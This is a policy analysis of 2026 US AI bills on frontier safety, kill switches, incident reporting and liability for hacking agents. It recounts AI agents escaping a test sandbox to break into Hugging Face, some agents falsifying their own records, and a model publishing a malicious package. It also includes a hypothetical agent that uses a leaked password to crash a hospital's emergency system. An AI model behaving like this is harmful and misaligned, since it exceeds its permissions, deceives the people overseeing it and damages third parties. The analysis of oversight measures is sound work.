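The section also protects companies. It would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic had to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June under pressure from Washington. Under the FRONTIER Act, an administration that wanted to force a suspension because of an imminent catastrophic risk would have to state its reasons and meet the deadlines. It could still restrict a model on other grounds.

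### The private verifiers

The verifier would be an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government would license to assess AI developers. To get a licence, an applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for testing a company's safeguards and keeping its methods up to date.

Nobody holds such a licence yet. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers then have a year from the first licence to hire a verifier. If the office uses the full 180 days, the requirement will take effect about a year and a half after enactment, or later if no applicant qualifies quickly. The June draft gave developers one year from enactment, whether or not any verifier was ready.

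The government has trouble hiring people who can judge a frontier model. Private verifiers could help because they can pay closer to what industry pays. They would also have much better access than the METR and Redwood reviewers had at OpenAI in the summer, when the company agreed on which questions the reviewers would answer. The bill requires developers to give verifiers all the records and systems they reasonably need, without redactions, and requires verifiers to disclose any limits on their work.

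The obvious weakness is that the developer chooses its verifier and presumably pays it, as companies do with financial auditors. Nothing in the bill stops Calder from replacing a strict verifier with a more lenient one. The bill tries to counter this by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether verifiers are independent.

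Victims could hardly ever sue a verifier, because they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The immunity makes sense if nobody would take the job without it, since no small organisation could insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster. But it also means that a careless verifier would risk little besides its licence.

The standard is also loose. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so the bill sets no ceiling on that risk. Two honest verifiers who agree on the chance of a disaster could still reach opposite conclusions if only one expects the model to cure diseases.

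### The dispute over state laws

Preemption caused the most trouble for the June draft. The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It exempted laws of general application, ordinary lawsuits, and rules on how people deploy and use AI.

The preemption clause went well beyond catastrophic risk. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a document from Trahan's office whose list of targets included the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on marking AI-generated content. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) presented the clause as raising the states' transparency, auditing and whistleblower rules to national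 standards.

There is a good argument for a single rule on development. A company trains a model once and sells the same model in every state, so the strictest state in effect regulates it for everyone. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* summarises the proponents' view that consistent national standards help innovation. Houchin, who had warned that fifty sets of rules would leave the country behind China, supported the July bill on similar grounds, calling guardrails and innovation "both necessary to stay ahead of our adversaries."

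Her argument about China is strongest against state laws that conflict with one another, but the three frontier laws so far are much alike. Fifty incompatible sets of state rules are possible, though they don't exist yet.

Trahan defended the clause in an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. She argued that Washington should regulate the model and the states should regulate its use, where AI affects decisions about people's housing, jobs and credit. She would accept preemption only in return for the strongest possible federal standard, saying, "A preemption provision in a bill with no meaningful federal standard is a moratorium." The three-year limit would force Congress to return to the subject. She contrasted this with the 1996 law that shields websites from lawsuits over what users post, Section 230, which Congress never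 had to re-examine.

AI safety groups objected immediately. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the existing minimum of state protection into a federal maximum. His group had already paid for advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose any ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to the risk of losing control of AI but thought it gave too little protection to justify overriding state laws.

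Hendrix says the clause's critics include the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, and two consumer advocacy groups, Public Citizen and Public Knowledge. The clause did not affect state rules on how employers use AI, which probably matter most to unions. But development is hard to separate from use. If a state required every hiring model to pass a discrimination test before sale, companies would surely argue that the state was regulating development. The draft's workforce title offered unions little in return, mostly data collection, studies and forecasts, along with disclosure rules for mass layoffs linked to AI.

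The House Democrats' Commission on AI also came out against the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The commission's co-chairs said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue." They include Ted Lieu of California, who had led the earlier bipartisan AI task force with Obernolte.

The July bill narrowed the clause to what developers disclose, who audits them, and which incidents they report to the government, and only as these relate to catastrophic risk. California's law on training data would probably survive, but the three state frontier laws would not. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names all three as the target. The clause itself is less clear. It bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations", and a company could spend years in court over whether "new" covers laws already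 in force.

The sponsors also removed the three-year limit, which Trahan had called critical in June. In the draft, the federal duties and the preemption would have expired together, so states would have regained their powers if Congress did nothing. The July bill makes both permanent. Companies get certainty and the public keeps the federal duties, but if those duties prove too weak, states can't add to them until Congress acts.

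Some critics decided that this was a good trade. Public Knowledge praised the July bill in a comment quoted in the Office of Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes auditing of AI companies, had worried about the June draft but praised the July bill's narrower preemption and stronger audits in a statement on Capitol Releases, a site that collects congressional press releases. Purser still wanted improvements. Sponsors pick favorable comments for press releases, but these groups had no obvious reason to flatter them.

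### Separate bills and a stalled one

The June draft was probably too big to pass in one piece. Its subjects belonged to several committees, and any of them could have held up the rest. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers thought the draft would not get out of committee because some companies and members of Congress opposed it. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. Splitting the draft let the sponsors advance the popular parts and renegotiate the rest.

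The part on CAISI advanced first, as H.R. 9363. The House science committee approved the bill in June with a fifth of the draft's funding and without the draft's plan for CAISI to license verifiers. This part was the easiest to support because it imposes no requirements on companies and does not address state laws.

The safety title became the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that on 23 July the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and, for some provisions, to the science committee. It recorded no further action by September. Obernolte and Trahan both sit on Energy and Commerce, but neither has a leadership role there, as IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* noted in June. Committee chairs largely decide which bills get a markup, so the sponsors could not force one.

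The White House gave Republicans little reason to hurry. In June, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as sceptical of putting strict requirements on companies. In September, the White House secured voluntary promises from the industry, and Congress then left Washington until after the midterms. In October, Anthropic circulated a rival draft, which Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

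Preemption remains the underlying problem. Obernolte had wanted a single national rule from the start, and companies gain little from a federal bill that leaves state laws in place. Many Democrats would not vote for a bill that displaced state laws. The July compromise satisfied some advocacy groups but did not lead to a committee vote.

### Trahan's rewrite

After Democrats won the House in November, Trahan no longer needed a Republican partner to get a hearing there. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might advance it without Obernolte. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors with little human involvement.

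The first change makes the federal standard a minimum. California could keep its law and tighten it, and Illinois could require stricter audits than the federal ones. This almost completely answers Carson's objection, but Obernolte would lose most of what he wanted, since companies would still have to follow the strictest state's rules. The federal rules would mainly help people in states without a frontier law.

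The provisions on self-improvement fill a gap in the July bill, which covers internal use of models but does not specifically address AI systems that do AI research. A company could keep a powerful model internal and use it to build the next one, and outsiders would depend on the quarterly summaries and the verifier to find out. The government would at least learn from an audit of this work how much of it humans still direct.

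In an early December comparison of the leading bills, Transformer reported that the revised version would still create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but would set no binding federal safety standards. Calder could still release a model that its verifier considered unsafe, as long as the danger was not imminent. A federal floor would let a state close that gap with a stricter law.

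## The AI Kill Switch Act and the bills on rogue agents

On 23 July 2026, the day Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a much shorter bill. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would require the largest AI companies to maintain a working way to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. It does not address audits, safety frameworks or state law.

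Lieu promoted the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face break-in, and Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reported concerns that it was a hasty reaction to a single incident. But the copy on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp of 13 July, before the attack became public. The earlier drafting date probably explains why the bill fits the incident so badly.

### What the bill requires

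The bill applies to companies that offer an AI system to others through a hosted service or a programming interface. The system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, and the company must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The revenue test is badly worded because it counts revenue "from such technology", which could mean one particular model. In that case, the bill would not cover a model released this year, since it earned nothing last year. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that would run the scheme, could fix this when it updates the definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

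CISA would have the same 90 days to write rules on the switch itself. Each company would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off its users, suspend a single account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The agency would also have to consider requiring less drastic measures, such as slowing the model's responses, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version. It would have to publish standards for carrying out a shutdown, but the bill wouldn't require companies to follow them or to rehearse a shutdown.

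The Secretary may issue an order after determining that one of four things has happened:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend, and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
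- a loss of control, which means that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second requires harm. The last is so broad that an agent might meet it by getting around a website's restrictions to finish a customer's task. None of the four applies to behavior during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws.

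Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but need not follow their advice. The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so it could suspend one account or end the whole service. The company must preserve the model's weights and activity records, tell users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. CISA then checks that it has, inspecting the premises if necessary. After a hearing, a company can be penalized $2 million a day for failing to maintain a switch and $20 million a day for defying an order.

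A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Unlike the Commerce Secretary's suspension orders under the FRONTIER Act, these orders have no end date.

### What a shutdown order can reach

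In *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026), the sponsors present the bill as a remedy for the Hugging Face break-in and the June restriction of Anthropic's models. The bill probably covers neither event. It exempts red-teaming and "other structured testing," and OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke out. A lawyer could argue that the exemption ended when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing," which might not require such an environment. In June, the government acted because researchers had found a way past a model's safeguards, which isn't among the bill's triggers.

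Some exemption makes sense, because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose and a company might test less if every success counted as an incident. The sponsors could have limited the exemption to behaviour that stays inside the test.

The bill imposes no duty to monitor, so if the same break-in happened in ordinary use, a company could still take about a week to notice it, as OpenAI did. The company would have to report the incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, and the Secretary couldn't act until someone had found it. By the time OpenAI noticed, Hugging Face had already locked the agents out. An order could still have protected OpenAI's own network, which the agents were then attacking, but OpenAI could switch off its own agents without an order once it knew what they were doing.

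The bill works better when agents are active on other people's computers. An agent can run commands on a stranger's server while the model that generates those commands runs on its developer's machines, so stopping the model stops the agent everywhere. If one customer's agent is causing the trouble, the company can suspend that account and leave other customers connected.

Shutting down a model doesn't undo what it has already done. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published would have stayed in the public registry until somebody removed it, and stolen passwords would still work. It would be worse if a model copied its own weights to an outside computer. The bill treats a model's unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss of control, so the Secretary could issue an order, but the company that received it would have no control over the copy.

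Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, pose the same problem from the day of release. Rep. Ted Lieu acknowledged in a CNBC interview, reproduced by his office in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), that the bill as written would not affect such models because people "can change whatever it is they want" once they have the files. A developer that also sells access to its open model could switch off its own service, but not anyone else's copy.

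Lieu did not rule out adding open-weight models to the reporting rules later. CISA could go further, because when it updates the definitions it must consider how developers make their weights available. If it extended the shutdown duty to downloadable models, no developer could comply, and the rule would effectively ban releasing weights.

### The objections

Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers who want kill switches have left it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. Lieu and Moran's bill settles who decides. It is vaguer about what an order would cover, because it doesn't specify whether an order against one model extends to its modified copies or successors, as a suspension under the FRONTIER Act would. Its loose definition of loss of control leaves it mostly to the Secretary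 to decide when a shutdown is justified.

The Secretary who would issue a shutdown order serves the president, and critics fear that the power could become a political weapon. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* reports that the Trump administration had already barred Anthropic from federal use and called it "radical left" after the company refused to let Claude be used for autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. The lack of an end date, and a first appeal that goes back to the official who issued the order, strengthen this objection.

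In *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*, Lieu (2026) replies that Washington has already shut models down without such a law. In June it used export controls, which were not designed for AI emergencies and offered no measured steps. Lieu argues that emergencies are the wrong time to invent a procedure. This is a good argument for a statute, but the bill would leave the export powers in place, so an administration could choose whichever tool had fewer conditions. The FRONTIER Act would rule out that choice for imminent catastrophic risks.

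Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, avoided the problem by leaving the switch with the companies. On 16 September, he tried to advance the AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy refused because another study would cause more delay.

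Lieu's thresholds would exempt almost every maker of medical software, but software that runs on a large company's model stops working when that model is shut down. CyberScoop's opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* warns that agents are becoming part of banking, power grids and water systems. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) explains that the June restriction applied only to foreign nationals, but every user lost access because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality.

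Lieu answers that the government would restrict a model first and shut it down only as a last resort. The bill's safeguards are weaker than that. CISA must consider the danger to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, but the Secretary doesn't have to weigh that danger when issuing an order, and users learn of the order only afterwards. A short amendment requiring the Secretary to consider the effect on users would bring the bill into line with Lieu's description.

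The opinion piece mainly argues that a kill switch is itself a weakness attackers could exploit. It compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with guaranteed access for the government. Researchers found a serious flaw in it within a year. The comparison is strained, as the piece partly concedes. The Clipper Chip gave officials access to private messages, while this bill gives Homeland Security no direct connection to anyone's model. A company that hosts its own model can already turn it off, so the bill would add little that a hacker could use.

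The bill's effect on foreign customers is a harder problem. The day before the bill appeared, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" over US technology, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). A law with that name would make the diplomats' job harder. But foreign governments have known since June that Washington could cut them off, so publishing limits on that power might reassure them more than saying nothing.

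Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law quickly enough to stop an intrusion. The summer's timeline supports this. Thierer also expects companies to do the minimum and then stop "competing on safety". Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which backs the bill, argues the opposite in the sponsors' announcement, saying that developers who can control their agents will win customers from those who can't. Neither offers much evidence. Lieu says the bill would not slow anyone down, because it applies after a company has finished its model. He is largely right, which makes the argument about the race with China weaker against this bill than against a licensing requirement. But because the bill applies so late, it also cannot keep a dangerous model off the market, which may be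 why Lieu promised a stricter bill on checks before release.

### Reporting, tracking and disclosure

A month earlier, Moran had introduced a separate bill that deals with the Kill Switch Act's biggest gap, which is that officials may never hear about an incident. Under the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would decide which developers and models pose significant risks, and those developers would have seven days to report dangerous behaviour. This includes a model's attempts to evade oversight, deceive evaluators or get into systems without permission, even if nobody is hurt.

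The bill also requires reports on dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, and on evidence that a model can speed up AI research without being prompted. It covers near misses too, when only luck or someone else's action prevented serious harm.

Moran's exemption for tests is much better than the one in the Kill Switch Act. It applies only when an evaluation meant to provoke the behaviour was the sole cause, the model is not in commercial use, and the behaviour doesn't suggest that the model would act similarly in commercial use. The Hugging Face break-in would probably not have been exempt, since ExploitGym was supposed to provoke hacking inside a sandbox and one of the models was already on sale. The table compares the deadlines using 19 July, when OpenAI received its first alert.

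| | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline after the developer knows | 15 days | 7 days | 72 hours |
| Report due if the developer knew on 19 July | 3 August | 26 July | 22 July |
| Incidents during tests | Exempt | Exempt only in narrow cases | Exempt only for deception that testers provoke |
| Report goes to | Homeland Security | Commerce | Commerce |

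Moran's bill would protect developers that report incidents. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and no government could use the information to regulate or punish that developer, except for breaking the reporting rules. Officials could still act on the information to prevent a danger to the public. These protections should encourage honest reporting, which matters because much of what is known about the summer's incidents came from the companies. But a regulator that learned of a careless safety practice from a report would have to prove it with other evidence, and the public would not see the reports. Congressional leaders would hear of an imminent danger within 48 hours. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists Moran as the only sponsor, so the bill isn't formally bipartisan.

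The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Josh Gottheimer and the New York Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 9 September, would help organisations deal with AI agents that enter their networks. It would give NIST a year to write standards for finding every agent on a network, verifying who built and operates it, monitoring its actions and revoking its access. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the standards would cover tamper-proof logs. Such logs would have helped METR's reviewers, who found that some of OpenAI's agents had falsified their own records.

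Most organisations could ignore the standards, but *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office, states that federal agencies and contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and use agents. That could spread the safeguards widely, because software makers rarely want to make a separate product for the government. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, supports the bill, as do GoDaddy and Infoblox, which work with internet addresses and network services and could profit from the new standards. Verified identities would be less effective against an agent that logs in with stolen credentials, as OpenAI's did, though careful monitoring might still detect it.

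The oldest of these proposals is the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced it with Lawler and the California Democrat Sara Jacobs in March, before the summer's incidents. The bill would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, to require developers to publish information about a model's training data, intended uses and known risks, its test results on subjects such as medicine and weapons, and their procedures for monitoring incidents. The FTC would enforce these rules the way it enforces rules against deceptive business practices. Beyer told Bloomberg Government, in *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, that the sponsors wanted to avoid both Europe's "heavy-touch" law and the "Wild West".

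Customers could use this information to choose a model, but it wouldn't stop an agent that had already gone wrong. The bill does cover some models the Kill Switch Act leaves out. It applies to any general-purpose model with more than 10 million downloads a month and exempts only "fully open-source" ones, a term it doesn't define. If the FTC decided that a developer had to publish its training data as well as its weights to qualify for the exemption, many open-weight models would fall under the disclosure rules.

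## The Senate bills on testing and liability

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, want federal testers to examine the most powerful models before anyone outside the company can use them, whereas shutdown orders and incident reports matter only once a model is running. In mid-September 2026 they wrote to the leaders of Congress to demand a vote on their bill. They argued that the summer's break-ins had removed any doubt about the damage agents could do, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough."

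### The Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill

The senators introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, on 29 September 2025, before the break-ins. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) shows that they wanted a vote on that bill rather than a successor.

The bill would give the testing to the Energy Department rather than CAISI, which makes some sense because the department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and is used to secret work. It would have 90 days to set up a programme of classified tests that estimate how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, deception of the people in charge, threats to critical infrastructure and weaponisation by a foreign adversary. It also covers "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", which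 no laboratory knows how to measure. Testers would have to attack each model at least as hard as they expect real attackers to, and then give the developer a report.

The definition of loss of control is about as loose as the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, since it includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions. The looseness does less harm here because a bad result goes into a report and doesn't trigger a shutdown.

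The bill applies to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold California uses, but it has no revenue or spending test. It would therefore cover a well-funded laboratory with no sales, which the FRONTIER Act mostly does not cover. It would also cover anyone who "substantially modifies" such a model, so a startup that reworked a large open model could have the same duties as OpenAI. The Energy Secretary could propose a different threshold, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. Congress rarely passes legislation on AI, so the threshold would probably stay where it is.

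Developers would have to take part in the programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody could release or sell a covered model without complying, and publishing an open model's weights would count as a release. The fine would be at least $1 million a day with no maximum, whereas the FRONTIER Act caps the fine for most violations at $1 million a day.

The bill sets no pass mark, so it doesn't create a licence in the strict sense. A developer whose model did badly would receive a report on the risks and could still release the model. But the bill might work like a licence, because it never explains when a developer has "participated". If signing up is enough, a company could release its model before the tests began. If the tests have to finish first, the department could delay a release indefinitely, because the bill sets no deadline for testing. It also provides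 no new money, which could lengthen the wait. The missing deadline is the gap Congress would most need to close, and a fixed limit like the one in Gottheimer's House bill would close it.

The ban on release is also limited to access "outside the custody of the developer". The duty to take part starts earlier, when a company takes steps towards a training run. The department could therefore ask to examine an internal model, but the company could keep using it in the meantime. The ban would not have stopped OpenAI from testing the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

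Hawley and Blumenthal seem to have intended the programme as a first stage. Within 360 days the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, including any licensing requirements, and then update the plan every year. If AI that outperforms people at nearly everything seemed likely, the department would also have to propose ways for the government to manage it, "including potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

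Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post on the bill, notes that it gives the department no direct power to regulate but argues that mandatory disclosure backed by fines is regulation in practice and is certain to grow. It probably will, since the bill orders the department to recommend what should come next, though supporters would say that is the purpose. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objects more broadly that the testing bill and a liability bill Hawley introduced at about the same time would set back American AI and the economy.

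Like Hawley, the Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn is interested in the idea. A 2026 draft of a much longer AI bill from her office contains a title with the same section headings as the Hawley-Blumenthal programme. But the Senate sent S. 2938 to its Commerce Committee, whose chairman, the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, was negotiating a different bill.

### The talks among Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz

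Cruz was working with John Thune of South Dakota, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, to rewrite a bill that Thune and Klobuchar had introduced in 2023. Under the original bill, developers of the riskiest systems would have certified their own compliance with federal standards. The new version was much tougher. It also had the best chance of reaching the floor, because the majority leader and the committee chairman were both working on it.

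Nobody published the drafts, so accounts of them come from aides and lobbyists, who may have had reasons to be selective. According to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, developers of the most advanced models would have had a "duty of care" to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could have gone to federal court. States would have lost the power to enforce their own laws on certain dangers, such as models that help someone design a nuclear or biological weapon. A few days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the Commerce Secretary could have demanded evidence of reasonable precautions and sent government auditors to test products.

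A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. Courts have long applied it, and it doesn't go out of date the way a list of required tests does. But a company can't be sure in advance what will satisfy it. Reuters could not find out what the negotiators meant by "reasonable". If the Commerce Secretary decided, the standard could change with each administration.

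On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that they disagreed about how far it should go. By 29 September the talks were at a standstill, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz told the reporters that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress, and added, "I'm frustrated by that."

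The senators have not listed their disagreements, but judging by their public statements, one was probably scope. Cruz said the aim was to deal with catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". A bill limited to those would not cover an AI agent that broke into a company's servers. Klobuchar spoke of "the greatest risks posed by AI models" and wanted developers to work with government experts to test the models.

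State law was another. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) quotes Cruz as saying that federal standards "must also address the burgeoning patchwork of state laws." On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals had asked the Senate for nearly the opposite, that federal law be only a floor for the states. In the same letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published, they also asked for mandatory independent audits and for binding safety standards set by the government without companies' involvement. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen and Consumer Reports to the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies. Public Knowledge also signed, although it had praised the FRONTIER Act, which would override some state laws.

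The letter doesn't propose a particular standard, which made it easier for such different groups to sign. It still shows how little room the negotiators had. The reported draft would have failed the test on state law, and the signatories might not have accepted a duty of care as a binding standard either.

The senators also disagreed about who should have the power to stop a release. On 29 September Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent. It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards, and required developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Cruz objected that this gave too much authority to the board and the department, and wanted a role for "independent judges". Judges would make it harder for an administration to punish a company it disliked.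 They are slow, but delay matters less for an unreleased model than for one that is already causing damage.

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her own framework on 7 October. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the framework would require developers to promptly report loss of control over agents, failures of important safeguards and unsafe recursive self-improvement.

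President Trump was a bigger obstacle than any of these disputes. He said in mid-September that existing law was enough, but Thune told Kight (2026), in *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*, that Trump was "not really dug in". Six days after that interview appeared, Trump promised that he would "never stifle" AI, as AP reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). The voluntary commitment he signed with AI executives the same day said that writing its steps into law might make sense "over time", which is weak support for Thune's view.

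By November Cruz had told the Associated Press he hoped both parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress, WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reported. Thune and Cruz will then be in the minority, and Cantwell would normally take over the Commerce Committee. Hawley and Kennedy have sponsored AI bills of their own and Thune has endorsed guardrails for frontier models, so the four Republican votes needed to end debate look possible, though any of these three might oppose a bill that leaves state laws alone. The eleven Republican votes needed to override a veto look much harder to get.

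### Hawley's plan to make companies pay

Hawley's other approach doesn't depend on a regulator. On 1 October he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to companies whose agents hack. At a Senate hearing the day before, Hawley compared agents to other products. He argued that if a company recklessly makes an agent that crashes a hospital emergency room, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible."

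Suppose a billing company sends an agent to look up unpaid claims on that hospital's website. The agent runs on a model from Calder, the hypothetical developer in the FRONTIER Act example. The site refuses the request, so the agent finds a staff password left exposed online, logs in to the hospital's servers and crashes the system that runs the emergency department. The hospital turns ambulances away for two days and loses $4 million. Nobody at either company intended this or knew about it.

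| Basis for the claim | Proof against the billing company | Proof against Calder |
|---|---|---|
| Current federal hacking law | It intended the unauthorised access | The same |
| Negligence under state law | It used the agent without reasonable care | It built or monitored the agent without reasonable care |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | It knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused the damage | It knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack, and lacked reasonable safeguards |
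| Strict liability for developers | Not covered | The agent caused the damage |

The hospital's loss is far above the $5,000 minimum for a civil suit under the hacking law, but the suit would probably fail because neither company acted intentionally. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that the hospital could still sue for negligence. The billing company could not simply blame the software, since the standard summary of American agency law treats a program as its user's instrument. Calder would be harder to sue successfully today, because courts have only started to treat AI systems as products whose makers are responsible for defects.

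The Hawley-Murphy bill would make Calder much easier to sue. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes the standard of proof for developers. The first half of the standard would be easy to meet, because frontier developers measure how well their models hack. The parties would fight over the second half. Calder would point to its monitoring software, and the hospital would answer that any decent monitor should notice an agent using a stranger's password. Most of the evidence would be in Calder's records. A court could order Calder to hand them over, but agents can falsify records, as some of OpenAI's agents did.

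The test for the billing company is odder, because recklessness normally means ignoring a known risk, and software has no state of mind in law. A court would probably look at how the company had used the agent, which fits Hawley's description of the rule. The company would probably win if it had given the agent an ordinary task and ordinary permissions, and Calder would then have to pay.

Calder might then try to recover the money from its customer, the billing company. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI providers now makes business customers "solely responsible" for its system's mistakes. The billing company signed that contract but the hospital didn't, so the clause couldn't defeat the hospital's claim. The *AI LEAD Act*, the liability bill that Hawley introduced in September 2025 with the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin, has a title on "unconscionable" limits on liability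 aimed at clauses of this kind.

If the hospital had instead run the agent itself with a valid login, and the agent had crashed the same system while deleting old files, this probably wouldn't be hacking, because the hospital had allowed the agent in. The Hawley-Murphy bill would then not help, but the AI LEAD Act might. According to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee, it would let private parties and attorneys general sue a developer over a defective design or a failure to warn. The two bills complement each other fairly well, although Hawley's emergency-room example blurs the difference between them.

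Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate hearing that ordinary negligence law was flexible enough to reach AI agents but urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Under strict liability, the hospital would have to prove only that the agent caused the damage, however careful Calder had been. In the House, Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties like the hospital to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

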